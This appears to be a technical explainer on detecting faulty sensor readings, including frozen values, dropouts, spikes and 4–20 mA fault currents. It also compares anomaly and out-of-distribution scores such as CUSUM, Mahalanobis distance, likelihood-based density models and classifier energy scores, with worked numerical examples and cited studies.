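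The repetition test detects the frozen sensor at minute 6, three minutes after the fault began, but it can also raise false alarms because healthy sensors sometimes repeat readings. If a healthy reading equals the previous one half the time, at random, a day contains about 1,440 × 0.5 × 0.5^(k−1) runs of at least k equal readings. That gives 45 false alarms a day for k = 5, 1.4 a day for k = 10, and one in about two years for k = 20. Setting k = 20 delays the alarm for a frozen sensor to 18 minutes after the fault begins, and may still not prevent frequent false alarms. In a very steady room, where nine readings in ten equal the one before, it would give 19 a day.

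A coarse digital scale has the same effect. If a thermometer reports to the nearest half degree and the room warms by 0.05 °C a minute, the reading changes only every ten minutes. A flow meter behind a valve that stays shut may correctly report zero for weeks. Engineers can suspend the test while the valve is closed, but the software needs the valve's position as a second input.

If electrical noise makes a jammed sensor flicker between 18.0 and 18.1 °C, each flicker restarts the count of equal readings, so only the low-variance test catches the fault. ODWGtools' *real time quality control*, a guide to software for checking water data, lists a flat-line test for repeated values and an attenuation test for a fall in variance.

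The timestamp and counter tests don't use the sensor's values. A timestamp test finds a dropout as soon as a reading is overdue, if the test runs before other software fills the gap. QARTOD, the programme that produced the IOOS manual, requires a timing and gap test.

Timestamps can be misleading if a gateway, a device that relays sensor data, resends the last value with the current time. The values then repeat whether the link has failed or the sensing element has jammed. A message counter can distinguish the two faults because the sensor numbers each new message, so the count stops rising when the link fails but keeps rising when the sensing element jams. However, a counter that returns to 0 after 15 doesn't show the loss of exactly 16 messages.

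### Currents reserved for faults

Many industrial sensors transmit a reading as an electric current, where 4 mA represents the bottom of the range and 20 mA the top. If thermometer A worked this way, with a range of −40 to 60 °C, a current of I milliamps would mean a temperature of −40 + 100 × (I − 4)/16 °C. At 18 °C it would send 13.28 mA.

The scale starts at 4 mA so that zero current can indicate a fault. On a scale of 0 to 20 mA, a broken wire and a reading at the bottom of the range both give no current, so they cannot be clearly distinguished, as the sensor manufacturer Baumer (2020) explains. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, standardised the fault currents in its recommendation NE 43. The table combines the limits in Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* with Baumer's explanation of the gaps between them.

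| Current | Meaning | Thermometer A, if software converts it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mA | broken wire or short circuit to ground | −65 °C |
| up to 3.6 mA | fault | −42.5 °C or lower |
| 3.6 to 3.8 mA | safety margin, which sensors should not use | – |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | valid reading, including slightly out of range | −41.3 to 63.1 °C |
| 20.5 to 21.0 mA | safety margin, which sensors should not use | – |
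| 21.0 mA and above | fault | 66.3 °C or higher |

A short circuit to the positive supply drives the current above the valid range. A sensor can also be designed to send a fault current, for example after it fails a self-test. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the main changes in the new edition are a safety margin for control systems that detect the signal and guidance on how devices behave during startup.

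The scheme makes broken wires easy to detect, but a thermometer stuck at 18 °C keeps sending a valid 13.28 mA. Some wiring faults can also go undetected. Schneider Electric's *Error Detection*, part of the manual for a 4–20 mA safety module, warns that the module may not detect a short circuit between signal lines.

A high current doesn't always mean the sensor is broken. ICS Schneider, a supplier of pressure sensors, gives the example of a sensor that sent 21 mA because a pump was producing pressure peaks above the sensor's range.

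Software can also discard the fault signal before a detector receives it. If a driver limits every current to between 4 and 20 mA, a broken wire reads as a steady −40.0 °C. A range test on temperature would catch that in a heated room, but not in a freezer that normally runs near −40 °C, so testing the raw current is safer.

### The SHORT, NOISE and CONSTANT rules

In 2010 Sharma and colleagues studied three rules for wireless sensor networks. They took the first two from 2006 work by Ramanathan and colleagues on sensors that monitored arsenic in groundwater.

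- **SHORT:** if the change between two successive readings exceeds a threshold, it is a SHORT fault.
- **NOISE:** if the standard deviation of N readings exceeds a threshold, all N are faulty.
- **CONSTANT:** if the standard deviation of N readings is zero, all N are faulty.

One way to choose a threshold for the NOISE rule is to divide a recording into groups of N readings, plot a histogram of the groups' standard deviations, and pick one of its peaks. This works best when healthy and faulty groups each form their own peak.

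Sharma and colleagues tested the first two rules by injecting faults into a lake buoy's chlorophyll readings. The SHORT rule raised no false alarms but missed many of the smaller spikes, which added 1.5 or 2 times the true reading. The NOISE rule caught all the medium and strong noise, but none of the weak noise that lasted only 100 readings. They did not test the CONSTANT rule this way.

The rules needed little data. In a later deployment by the same lake-monitoring project, the buoys had recorded for only about a day, which was not enough to train any of the study's other methods. The NOISE rule still worked, and it showed that 35% of the readings from the worst buoy were wrong.

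*The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier version of the rules on soil sensors, with less encouraging results. The work dates from about 2008. The sensors monitored turtle nests in Maryland. They recorded soil moisture and the temperature inside each sensor's box for five months, during which there were 21 major rainfalls.

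Gupchup and colleagues injected SHORT faults using Sharma and colleagues' formula, v + f·v, with f set to 0.5, 1 or 2 for box temperature and to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 for soil moisture. These faults made up 1.5% of the readings, and bursts of added noise made up another 6.5%. Gupchup and colleagues also changed the NOISE rule to flag windows with unusually low as well as unusually high variation, to cover constant faults.

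The methods, which also included a comparison between neighbouring sensors, flagged up to 45% of the readings taken during rain as faults. Soil moisture rises suddenly when rain begins, and the SHORT rule wrongly flags this rise as a spike. Many of these errors occurred in the first half hour of rain, when the data were most valuable. The SHORT rule worked well on box temperature, which has no such sudden rise.

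The NOISE rule worked less well on soil moisture, which hardly varies except when it rains. When the limits were wide enough to accept rain, the rule missed most of the actual faults. On box temperature, wider limits sharply reduced the false alarms but tripled the share of missed faults. Most of the false alarms came from the lower limit, which is needed to detect frozen sensors. This was probably because rainy weather flattened the usual daily swing in temperature.

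A rule that looks for unusual readings can therefore remove the events that a network exists to record. CMAR's *QC Overview* describes a more cautious practice at a Canadian marine research centre, where a flag can mean either "Suspect" or "Of Interest" and experts review the automatic test results. Gupchup and colleagues suggest storing suspicious readings until their pattern becomes clear. Rain produces a sudden rise and then slow drying, whereas a spike disappears at the next reading.

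These studies are now mainly of historical interest, but SensorFault-Bench and MuViS-C don't update their results, because neither benchmark tests detectors.

### Features of a window

A detector can also summarise each window with several numbers, called features, and compare them with the features of clean windows. This avoids a separate rule for each fault. If m_r is the average of (x − mean)^r over the window, common features are:

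- the mean
- the variance, m₂
- the skewness, m₃/m₂^1.5, which is positive when the most extreme readings lie above the mean
- the excess kurtosis, m₄/m₂² − 3, which is 0 for Gaussian data and large when a few readings are extreme
- the slope of the best-fitting straight line
- the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the one before

The simplest score standardizes each feature using its mean and standard deviation over clean windows, then takes the square root of the sum of the squares. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between features.

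Zhang and Huang (2015) used this distance in *A real-time, practical sensor fault-tolerant module for robust EMG pattern recognition* to check the muscle sensors that control an artificial hand. For each sensor, they computed four features over 160 milliseconds: the average size of the signal, the total length of its curve, how often the signal changed sign, and how often its slope changed sign. The features of a clean signal depend on the movement, so the score was the distance to the nearest of up to seven movements, including rest.

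They set the threshold using only clean data, so that false alarms would reduce movement recognition accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. When a sensor failed, their software removed it and recalculated the movement classifier in less than 4 milliseconds.

The choice of features determines which faults the distance can detect. Replacing one of 100 independent Gaussian readings with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by a reading of 5 raises the average square from 1 to (99 + 25)/100 = 1.24, so the variance rises by about 0.24. The average fourth power rises from 3 to (99 × 3 + 625)/100 = 9.22, so the excess kurtosis becomes 9.22/1.24² − 3, or about 3. The table compares each change with the feature's sampling deviation, which is how much the feature varies by chance between clean windows of 100 readings.

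| Feature | Change due to the spike | Sampling deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| Skewness | 0.8 | 0.24 | about 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | about 3 | 0.49 | about 6 |

This spike would barely change the variance but would clearly raise the kurtosis. A range limit at four standard deviations would also catch it, with less arithmetic. But kurtosis stays the same if the sensor's offset or scale changes, so it doesn't require an up-to-date estimate of the normal range.

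Kurtosis fails to reveal spikes when they are common. If 15 of the 100 readings become 5 and another 15 become −5, the variance rises to 8.2, but the excess kurtosis is about −0.2, close to its normal value. A detector that uses both variance and kurtosis can catch single spikes as well as bursts.

Readings taken close together are rarely independent, which makes the features less reliable. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95, 100 readings estimate the variance only about as well as five independent ones would. The standard deviation of the variance estimate then grows to roughly 0.6, which is too large to reliably detect a rise of 0.24. For such signals, computing the features from the changes between readings usually works better.

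A constant window has zero variance, so its kurtosis, skewness and autocorrelation are all 0/0, which is undefined. Software often represents the result as "not a number" (NaN). In most programming languages, testing whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false, so the fault can pass without an alarm. Replacing the undefined kurtosis with 0 can also hide the fault, because Gaussian data has an excess kurtosis of 0. A detector should check for zero variance before it calculates the other statistics.

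Even a score that includes the variance can miss a constant window if it treats the variance like any other feature. For the independent readings above, a variance of zero is about seven sampling standard deviations below the normal value of 1. But suppose a room's variance is close to zero on quiet nights and high on busy mornings, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Zero is then less than one standard deviation below average. Taking the logarithm of the variance, after adding a tiny constant, separates the quiet room from an exactly constant signal if the sensor's resolution is fine enough to record the room's small changes.

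### Running sums of deviations

A sensor may also shift by too little for any single reading to look abnormal. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. With z as the standardised reading, the sum for upward shifts is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k),

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero under normal conditions. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, covers downward shifts.

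With the common choices k = 0.5 and h = 5, the two sums give one false alarm in about 465 independent Gaussian readings and detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings. A limit at three standard deviations on single readings gives a similar rate of false alarms, one in 370, but takes about 44 readings to detect the same shift.

CUSUM is less suited to short faults. If the sum starts at zero, a single reading of 5 raises it to only 4.5, which is below the limit. The sum then usually falls back to zero over the next few readings.

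Whether and how quickly CUSUM detects a stuck sensor depends on the stuck value. If z stays at 3, the sum grows by 2.5 with each reading and exceeds 5 at the third. At 1 it takes 11 readings, and at 0.6 it takes 51. A value between −0.5 and 0.5 never triggers an alarm, because the allowance cancels each deviation. About 38% of Gaussian readings lie in that interval, so CUSUM would miss about that share of sensors that froze at a random healthy reading. It would also miss every dropout filled with the training mean, even though a sensor stuck at its mean greatly increased the errors of some virtual sensors.

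Slow changes also cause false alarms. Thermometer A frozen at 18 °C has a z of −1 and triggers an alarm at the eleventh frozen reading, but a healthy thermometer triggers the same alarm if the room stays at 18 °C for that long. CUSUM works better on residuals, the differences between a model's predictions and the readings, because a good model accounts for normal changes.

To detect frozen values, engineers can replace z − k in the formula with 0.5 − d², where d is the change between consecutive readings divided by its usual standard deviation. In healthy data d² averages 1, so the sum tends to fall. When a sensor freezes, d is zero and the sum grows by 0.5 per reading, whatever the stuck value. A flicker of 0.1 °C in thermometer A would reset a count of equal readings, but it only reduces one step of this sum from 0.5 to about 0.475. A room with a steady temperature can still cause a false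 alarm.

### Choosing the window length

Long windows make small, lasting shifts easier to detect but short faults harder to detect. The table shows this for independent Gaussian readings, with each change measured in sampling deviations.

| Readings in the window | Rise in variance from one reading of 5 | Change in mean from a lasting shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 5 |
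| 400 | 0.8 | 10 |

Making the window four times as long halves the signal from the spike and doubles the signal from the shift. A detector may therefore need a short window for spikes and a long one for shifts, but using both causes more false alarms.

A long window mainly delays the detection of constant faults. The CONSTANT rule requires every reading in the window to be equal. The buoy in Sharma and colleagues' injection tests took a reading every 8 seconds, so a window of 100 readings lasts over 13 minutes. With that window, the rule would never detect a ten-minute freeze, even though the freeze produces about 75 equal readings in a row. A repetition test with a limit of 20 would detect it in under three minutes.

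Very long windows can also mix different normal conditions. In fault-free chlorophyll data, Sharma and colleagues found that windows of 1,000 readings produced several peaks in the histogram of standard deviations. Choosing one of the higher peaks as the threshold would have caused false alarms.

Overlapping windows reduce the delay because the detector doesn't have to wait for a whole new window. Zhang and Huang calculated a new score every 20 milliseconds from the last 160 milliseconds of data. But a single spike appears in eight successive windows and can raise eight alarms, so there can be more alarms than faults.

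### Intermittent dropouts and memory

A loose connection may cause many brief dropouts instead of one long one. In *Learning faults in time*, Mazloum, Portugal and Couceiro (2026) argue that a classifier that uses only the current measurements cannot reliably detect intermittent faults. Their evidence comes from motors cutting out in simulated robot boats, not from sensor dropouts.

Each boat observed its neighbours through five measurements, including motor speeds and distances. A faulty boat's motors cut out only after it had sampled the water in detail for a period, made three turns in alternating directions and moved to a different zone, in that order. Healthy boats also sometimes stopped to take measurements.

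Suppose two boats have identical measurements now, but only one has gone through the sequence that leads to the fault. The correct answers differ, but a classifier that uses only the current measurements must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them no matter how much data it was trained on.

Mazloum and colleagues compared a set of decision trees that used the current measurements with an LSTM that used the last 51 seconds. Among stationary boats, the trees had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance, and the LSTM had 0.99. Both scored 0.99 on the full test set because most of the healthy boats were moving and easy to recognise. The trees' full-set AUROC therefore did not reflect their failure on stationary boats or the fact that 57% of their alarms were false.

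The result depends on how Mazloum and colleagues defined the fault. They made the correct answer depend on earlier events, so a method that ignored those events was bound to fail. They also did not give the trees statistics from a longer window, and left that comparison to future work. Both models learned from labelled faults, which most OOD detectors do not have.

The argument applies to sensor dropouts only if software fills the gaps. If the gaps are marked instead, a detector can identify a missing reading immediately, without storing earlier readings. But if the software repeats the last value, a filled reading of 18.0 °C is identical to a real one, and a detector can distinguish them only by checking the neighbouring readings.

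A window may not help if its features ignore the order of the readings. Shuffling the readings leaves their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis unchanged, so these statistics cannot distinguish a steady rise from the same values jumping up and down. Slope, autocorrelation and counts of consecutive repeated values do depend on the order.

Counting repeated readings may be enough to detect scattered dropouts. Suppose 10% of a healthy sensor's readings equal the one before, at random, so that a window of 100 contains about 10 repeats, with a standard deviation of 3. If a loose connection loses one reading in five and the software fills each gap with the last value, the count rises to about 28, six standard deviations above normal. A test for ten equal readings in a row would almost never detect this fault.

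## Distance and density scores

The Mahalanobis distance, which Zhang and Huang applied to window features, can also score raw readings. It belongs to a family of detectors that learn where clean data lie and raise an alarm when an input is too far from them or falls where clean data are rare. Their main weakness is that they can rate a stuck sensor as more normal than a working one.

### Mahalanobis distance for two thermometers

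For a vector of readings x, with training mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean data vary little. If the standardised readings of thermometers A and B are a and b, and their correlation is 0.9, this becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19 = b² + (a − 0.9b)²/0.19.

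The b² term measures how unusual B is on its own. The other term measures how far A is from the value that B predicts. D² is 0 when both thermometers read 0, but rises to 4/0.19, or about 21.05, when A is stuck at 0 while B reads 2.

When clean readings follow a bell curve, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per channel, so engineers can look up an alarm limit. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) uses such a limit to remove outliers from wind-turbine data. With two channels, D² exceeds 9.21 for 1% of clean pairs. At that limit, if A is stuck at its mean, the alarm goes off only when B is more than about 1.32 standard deviations from its own mean, which happens in roughly 19% of readings. The thermometer that froze at 18 °C scores 1.8, 5.3, 12.1 and 20.0 in minutes 3 to 6, so the alarm goes off at minute 5.

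Real data often need a higher limit than Gaussian data. In *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026), the working limit on D was often 30% or 40% higher. For the two thermometers, that would raise the limit on D² to between 16 and 18, and thermometer A, if stuck at its mean, would trigger an alarm in only 6 to 9% of readings.

The inverse of Σ is unstable when two channels nearly duplicate each other, so Mittag and colleagues allow a small constant λ to be added to the diagonal of Σ. This makes a stuck sensor harder to detect. With λ = 0.1, the score of 21.05 falls to 11.0. One of the detectors in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) mixes 95% of the measured covariance with 5% of a scaled identity matrix, which would give a score of 14.9 here. Scores on clean data fall too, so resetting the limit on clean data recovers some of the lost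 sensitivity.

### Nearest neighbours and kernel density

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from x to the k-th closest training input:

d_k(x) = ‖x − x₍k₎‖.

Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve K of width h on each of the n training inputs and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ).

The score is −log p̂(x), which is high where training inputs are sparse.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, these scores don't depend on clean data forming a single oval cloud. Suppose a machine's temperature is near 0 when it idles and near 10 when it runs, with an average of 5. A dropout filled with the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, but both other scores flag it because no clean reading is close to 5. They have no such advantage for the two thermometers, because many clean pairs of readings lie close to the mean.

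With plenty of Gaussian training data, a kernel width of h has the same effect as adding h² to each variance, so h = 0.32 weakens the evidence about as much as λ = 0.1. A narrower kernel needs more data, and the amount grows steeply with the number of dimensions. Mittag and colleagues list high dimension and a badly chosen width as the method's main limitations.

These methods score a window of T readings from one sensor by treating it as a single point with T coordinates. Many first normalise each window. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) compares two ways to do this. The first subtracts the window's mean to remove its offset, and the second also divides by the window's standard deviation to remove its scale.

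Subtracting each window's mean makes all constant windows identical, whatever the stuck value. Dividing by the window's standard deviation then gives 0/0 for a constant window, and it magnifies the slight flicker of a jammed sensor to the size of a healthy signal. *Efficient Matrix Profile Computation Using Different Distance Functions* (2019) shows a series in which an anomaly stands out in plain distances but disappears after this scaling.

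A matrix profile records the distance from each window to the most similar other window in the same series, so it needs no clean training set. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this approach. But if a sensor stays frozen for two full windows, those windows are identical and the plain distance between them is zero. Using the k-th neighbour helps only if the freeze is too short to fill k + 1 separate windows. Comparing each window only with clean recordings is safer for finding long freezes.

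A distance score can rate a constant window as more normal than clean windows. The squared distance between two independent clean windows is, on average, twice the squared distance from a clean window to the mean. A signal stuck at the mean is therefore closer to typical clean windows than they are to each other.

### Why a constant signal can be more probable than real data

A simple model of a slowly changing sensor shows the problem exactly. In a first-order autoregressive model, each reading is a fraction of the previous one plus random noise:

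x(t) = 0.95 x(t − 1) + e(t).

If the noise e has a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, the readings have a variance of 1. The log-density of a window of 50 readings is a constant minus ½D², where

D² = x(1)² + Σ (x(t) − 0.95 x(t − 1))²/0.0975,

and the sum runs from t = 2 to 50.

Each of the 50 terms averages 1 in clean data, so D² averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. For a signal stuck at its mean, every term is 0. Its log-density is therefore 25 nats (units of the natural logarithm), or five standard deviations, above the average for clean sequences. Its density is the highest of any sequence, about 70 billion times that of an average clean one.

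If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect the coin. Each sequence with about 60 heads is less probable, but there are far more of them. Likewise, every random change in a healthy signal lowers its density a little. A stuck sensor has no such changes, so its signal can have a higher density than a healthy one.

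A one-sided test raises an alarm only when the density is too low. If the sensor is stuck c standard deviations from its mean throughout the window, D² is 2.26c². The 99% limit for 50 readings is 76.2, so c must exceed 5.8 to raise an alarm. Thermometer A could be stuck anywhere between about 8.4 and 31.6 °C without an alarm, whereas a range test with limits of 12 and 28 °C would catch stuck values near either end of that interval.

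The same score is very sensitive to short faults. A spike of two standard deviations raises D² by 78 on average, because the signal jumps away and back.

### What experiments with images found

Most of the evidence on learned density models comes from images. Many of these studies use normalising flows, neural networks that transform an input x through reversible steps into a vector z. Training makes z resemble Gaussian noise. The density of x is then

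log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|,

where J contains the derivatives of z with respect to x.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, trained the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Of all the image sets they tested, images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods. The AUROC for detecting them was 0.024, far worse than chance. When the researchers simplified images of random noise by averaging increasingly large blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose.

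Their remedy is to subtract a measure of complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

L(x) is the size of the input in bits after lossless compression, and both terms are per dimension. The score compares the trained model with the compressor, which acts as a general model for all inputs. This score raised the AUROC for the plain images from 0.024 to 1.000.

The same calculation works for the autoregressive signal. If thermometer A reports to the nearest 0.1 °C, the model needs 4.7 bits per reading to encode an average clean window and 4.0 bits per reading for a window stuck at the mean. A compressor can store 50 equal readings as one value and a count, in perhaps 16 bits, or 0.3 per reading, so S = 3.7 for the stuck window. For clean windows, no compressor can use fewer bits on average than the true model, so S averages 0 or less. If the stuck sensor switches at random between two neighbouring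 values, the compressor needs about one more bit per reading, and S falls to about 2.7.

In this example the useful evidence comes from the compressor, and simply counting repeated readings would provide much of it with less computation. The correction isn't reliable for images in general either. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested it on a flow trained on faces. For detecting photographs of house numbers, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.179, and the correction reduced it to 0.077.

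### Typical sets and two-sided tests

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a different explanation. A d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with unit variances has its highest density at the centre, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie about √d from the centre, in a region called the typical set. An input can therefore be abnormal because its density is either too high or too low.

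Their test raises an alarm when

|−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| > ε,

where M is the number of inputs tested together and H is the average of −log p over the training data. They set ε by resampling clean data held back from training. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten. But a different model, trained on pictures of clothing, flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters, because the two sets of images had almost the same likelihoods.

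For the autoregressive signal, a single window is enough to detect a sensor stuck at its mean. A two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags D² below 28.0 or above 79.5. It catches any stuck value within 3.5 standard deviations of the mean or more than 5.9 away. It misses values in between, such as thermometer A stuck at 30 °C, because the unusual level raises D² about as much as the missing variation lowers it.

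Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found a similar coincidence in images. They argue that flows place simple images closer to the centre of the space of z. In flows trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers were almost the same distance from the centre as the training photographs, about √3072, or 55.4. A two-sided test on that distance had an AUROC of 0.479 for house numbers, but above 0.999 for plain images, which were closer to the centre. When they modelled complexity and log p(z) together, the AUROC for house numbers rose to 0.915 with Glow.

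A two-sided test is also slow to detect a frozen value. Each frozen reading lowers the expected D² by about 1, so the expected value takes about 23 readings to fall from 50 to below 28. If the sensor recovers after 25 readings, the jump back adds about 14 on average, which can return D² to the normal range.

Quiet but healthy signals, such as those from a flow meter behind a closed valve, may cause false alarms on the "too likely" side. When Bomatter and colleagues applied the test to photographs, the images with the most abnormal scores were ordinary ones with plain backgrounds, the image equivalent of a quiet signal.

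Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, note that probability is density multiplied by volume, so a trained model can have a very narrow peak around simple images, with high density but almost no probability. They therefore estimate the number of directions in which an input can vary under the model, and treat the input as normal only if both this number and the likelihood are high. Their test wouldn't detect the stuck sensor in the autoregressive example, because that model has no narrow peak and the number of directions is about the same everywhere.

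Researchers disagree about whether the failures on images come from typicality or from errors in the trained models. The autoregressive example shows that density scores can fail without modelling errors, since its density is exactly right, but it doesn't settle which cause matters more for images.

### Whether the image results carry over to sensors

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a flow on 47 tabular data sets. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one data set and averaged 0.858, higher than for any of the 13 other detectors. The flow also did better than the two-sided test on every overall measure.

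They explain the difference from images with the entropy H, a measure of how varied data are. If P is the distribution of clean data, Q is the distribution of anomalies and the model is perfect, the average log-density of clean data exceeds that of anomalies by

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL measures how much Q differs from P. Anomalies look more probable when they are so much less varied than clean data that this sum is negative. Kim and colleagues argue that this is rarer in tables because they have fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images.

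These results support using density scores for a snapshot of a few sensors, but a long window from one sensor is more like an image. It has many dimensions, neighbouring readings are strongly correlated, and the readings vary very little when the sensor is stuck.

Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) provide the closest evidence from time series in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*. They trained a flow to convert readings into values that should follow a simple Gaussian pattern over time, then tested whether the values in each window followed it. In an artificial series with three altered stretches, their test found all three, while the likelihood missed the two with a changed amplitude. The likelihood did better on isolated spikes and on real recordings overall.

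In theory, such a test suits stuck sensors well. For the autoregressive signal, the standardised prediction errors e(t)/0.312 in a stuck window all equal 0.16c. Fifty equal values don't form a bell curve, so the test would catch any stuck level, including those the two-sided test misses. But this assumes an accurate model, and Baumgartner and colleagues report that flat sequences remain difficult because they make the flow hard to calibrate.

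Bomatter and colleagues applied a similar idea to images by testing whether the values in z looked like independent draws from a Gaussian. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, their test detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.105 for the likelihood and 0.790 for the two-sided test. Their test also gave high scores to some normal photographs with large plain areas, because the flow failed to turn those areas into Gaussian noise.

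A more basic objection, noted in the review *Machine Learning* (2025), is that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that whether x came from another source depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In one of its experiments, which used a network's internal features for images, making the covariance matrix less accurate steadily improved detection.

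For stuck sensors, engineers can specify the missing part of the ratio because they know that the fault repeats one value. The ratio is then high for a long constant window, whatever the stuck level. A repetition test is a simple version of this approach. The drawback is that someone has to describe the fault in advance, which density scores were meant to avoid.

### Which faults a one-sided score catches

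The table shows how two one-sided scores perform on faults in thermometer A, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One score uses A and B at a single moment, and the other applies the autoregressive model to 50 readings from A alone. The percentages for stuck values apply when the room's temperature is no longer related to the value at which A stuck, and those in the last column apply when the fault fills the window.

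| Fault in A | A and B at one moment | 50 readings from A |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the mean, 20 °C | caught in 19% of readings | missed |
| Stuck at 22 °C | 38% | missed |
| Stuck at 24 °C | 79% | missed |
| Stuck at 26 °C | over 99% | missed |
| Stuck at 60 °C | always caught | caught |
| Frozen at a random healthy reading | 35% on average | almost always missed |
| Short fault of 4 °C | about 95% | over 99% |
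| Dropout filled with 0 °C | always caught | caught |
| Dropout filled with the training mean | 19% | missed |
| Dropout filled with the last value | same as frozen | almost always missed |
| Dropout left as a gap | no score | no score |

Like the rate test, the window score can detect a sensor stuck at a distant value when the signal first jumps to that value. The alarm ends once the jump has left the window, so software must store it.

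Short dropouts give different results from those that fill the window. If software replaces a single missing reading with the training mean, D² rises by about 17.5 on average, and the window score detects about a quarter of these gaps. Longer gaps are harder to detect because the jumps at each end raise D² while the flat stretch between them lowers it. At about 19 readings, the two effects cancel on average. If the software instead repeats the last value for one missing reading, D² changes by less than 0.1 on average, so the dropout is very hard to detect.

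## Scores taken from the monitored network and from ensembles

Density scores require a second model that learns what clean data look like. Engineers can avoid training one by taking a score from the network that already processes the sensor data. Such a score can detect a fault only if the fault changes what that network computes.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

Suppose a classifier uses thermometers A and B to decide whether a room is warming, cooling or steady. Its last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

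p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the p_i. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

ODIN modifies this score in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) sets to 1,000, and it first moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the top probability. Clean inputs usually respond more to this step, which widens the gap between clean and unfamiliar ones. With x̃ for the shifted input, the score is

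ODIN(x) = max_i exp(z_i(x̃)/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x̃)/T).

The energy score uses the total size of the exponentials instead of their shares:

E(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Here T is usually 1, and high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The table compares the three scores for three sets of logits, without ODIN's input step.

| Logits | Maximum softmax | ODIN, T = 1,000 | Energy, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
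| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 0.33433 | −6.02 |
| 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.33383 | −3.20 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 0.33433 | −2.02 |

Every logit in the last row is 4 lower than in the first. The probabilities are the same, so only the energy differs. ODIN's values are all close to 1/3, but a threshold can still separate them.

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu and Owens, 2020) reported that, for a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 by 18 percentage points compared with the softmax score. In this literature, FPR95 usually means the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of clean ones. This is the reverse of the definition used earlier for the thermometers.

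As *ReAct* (2021) notes, all three scores work on the K outputs of a classifier. They therefore don't suit a virtual sensor or a forecaster, which estimates a continuous quantity. With a single output, the softmax probability is always 1 and the energy is the output with its sign reversed. An energy alarm on a heart-rate estimator, for example, would go off whenever the estimated heart rate was low.

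### Distances between internal features

The Mahalanobis distance can also be used on a network's features, the numbers f(x) that it computes just before its output layer. For a classifier, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean μ_c:

M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. This score doesn't use the class outputs, so engineers can adapt it to a virtual sensor by using one mean for all the training data. The Mahalanobis detector in OOD-RL-Bench is a different one: Mittag and colleagues apply it to the lander's raw states and movements, so their results don't show how well the feature version works.

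### Faults that leave the features looking normal

Training may have given the failed channel almost no weight, as it probably did for many channels in the chemical-plant data. If a fault doesn't affect the features, no score computed from them can detect it. The model's output is then safe, but the operator won't learn that the sensor needs repair.

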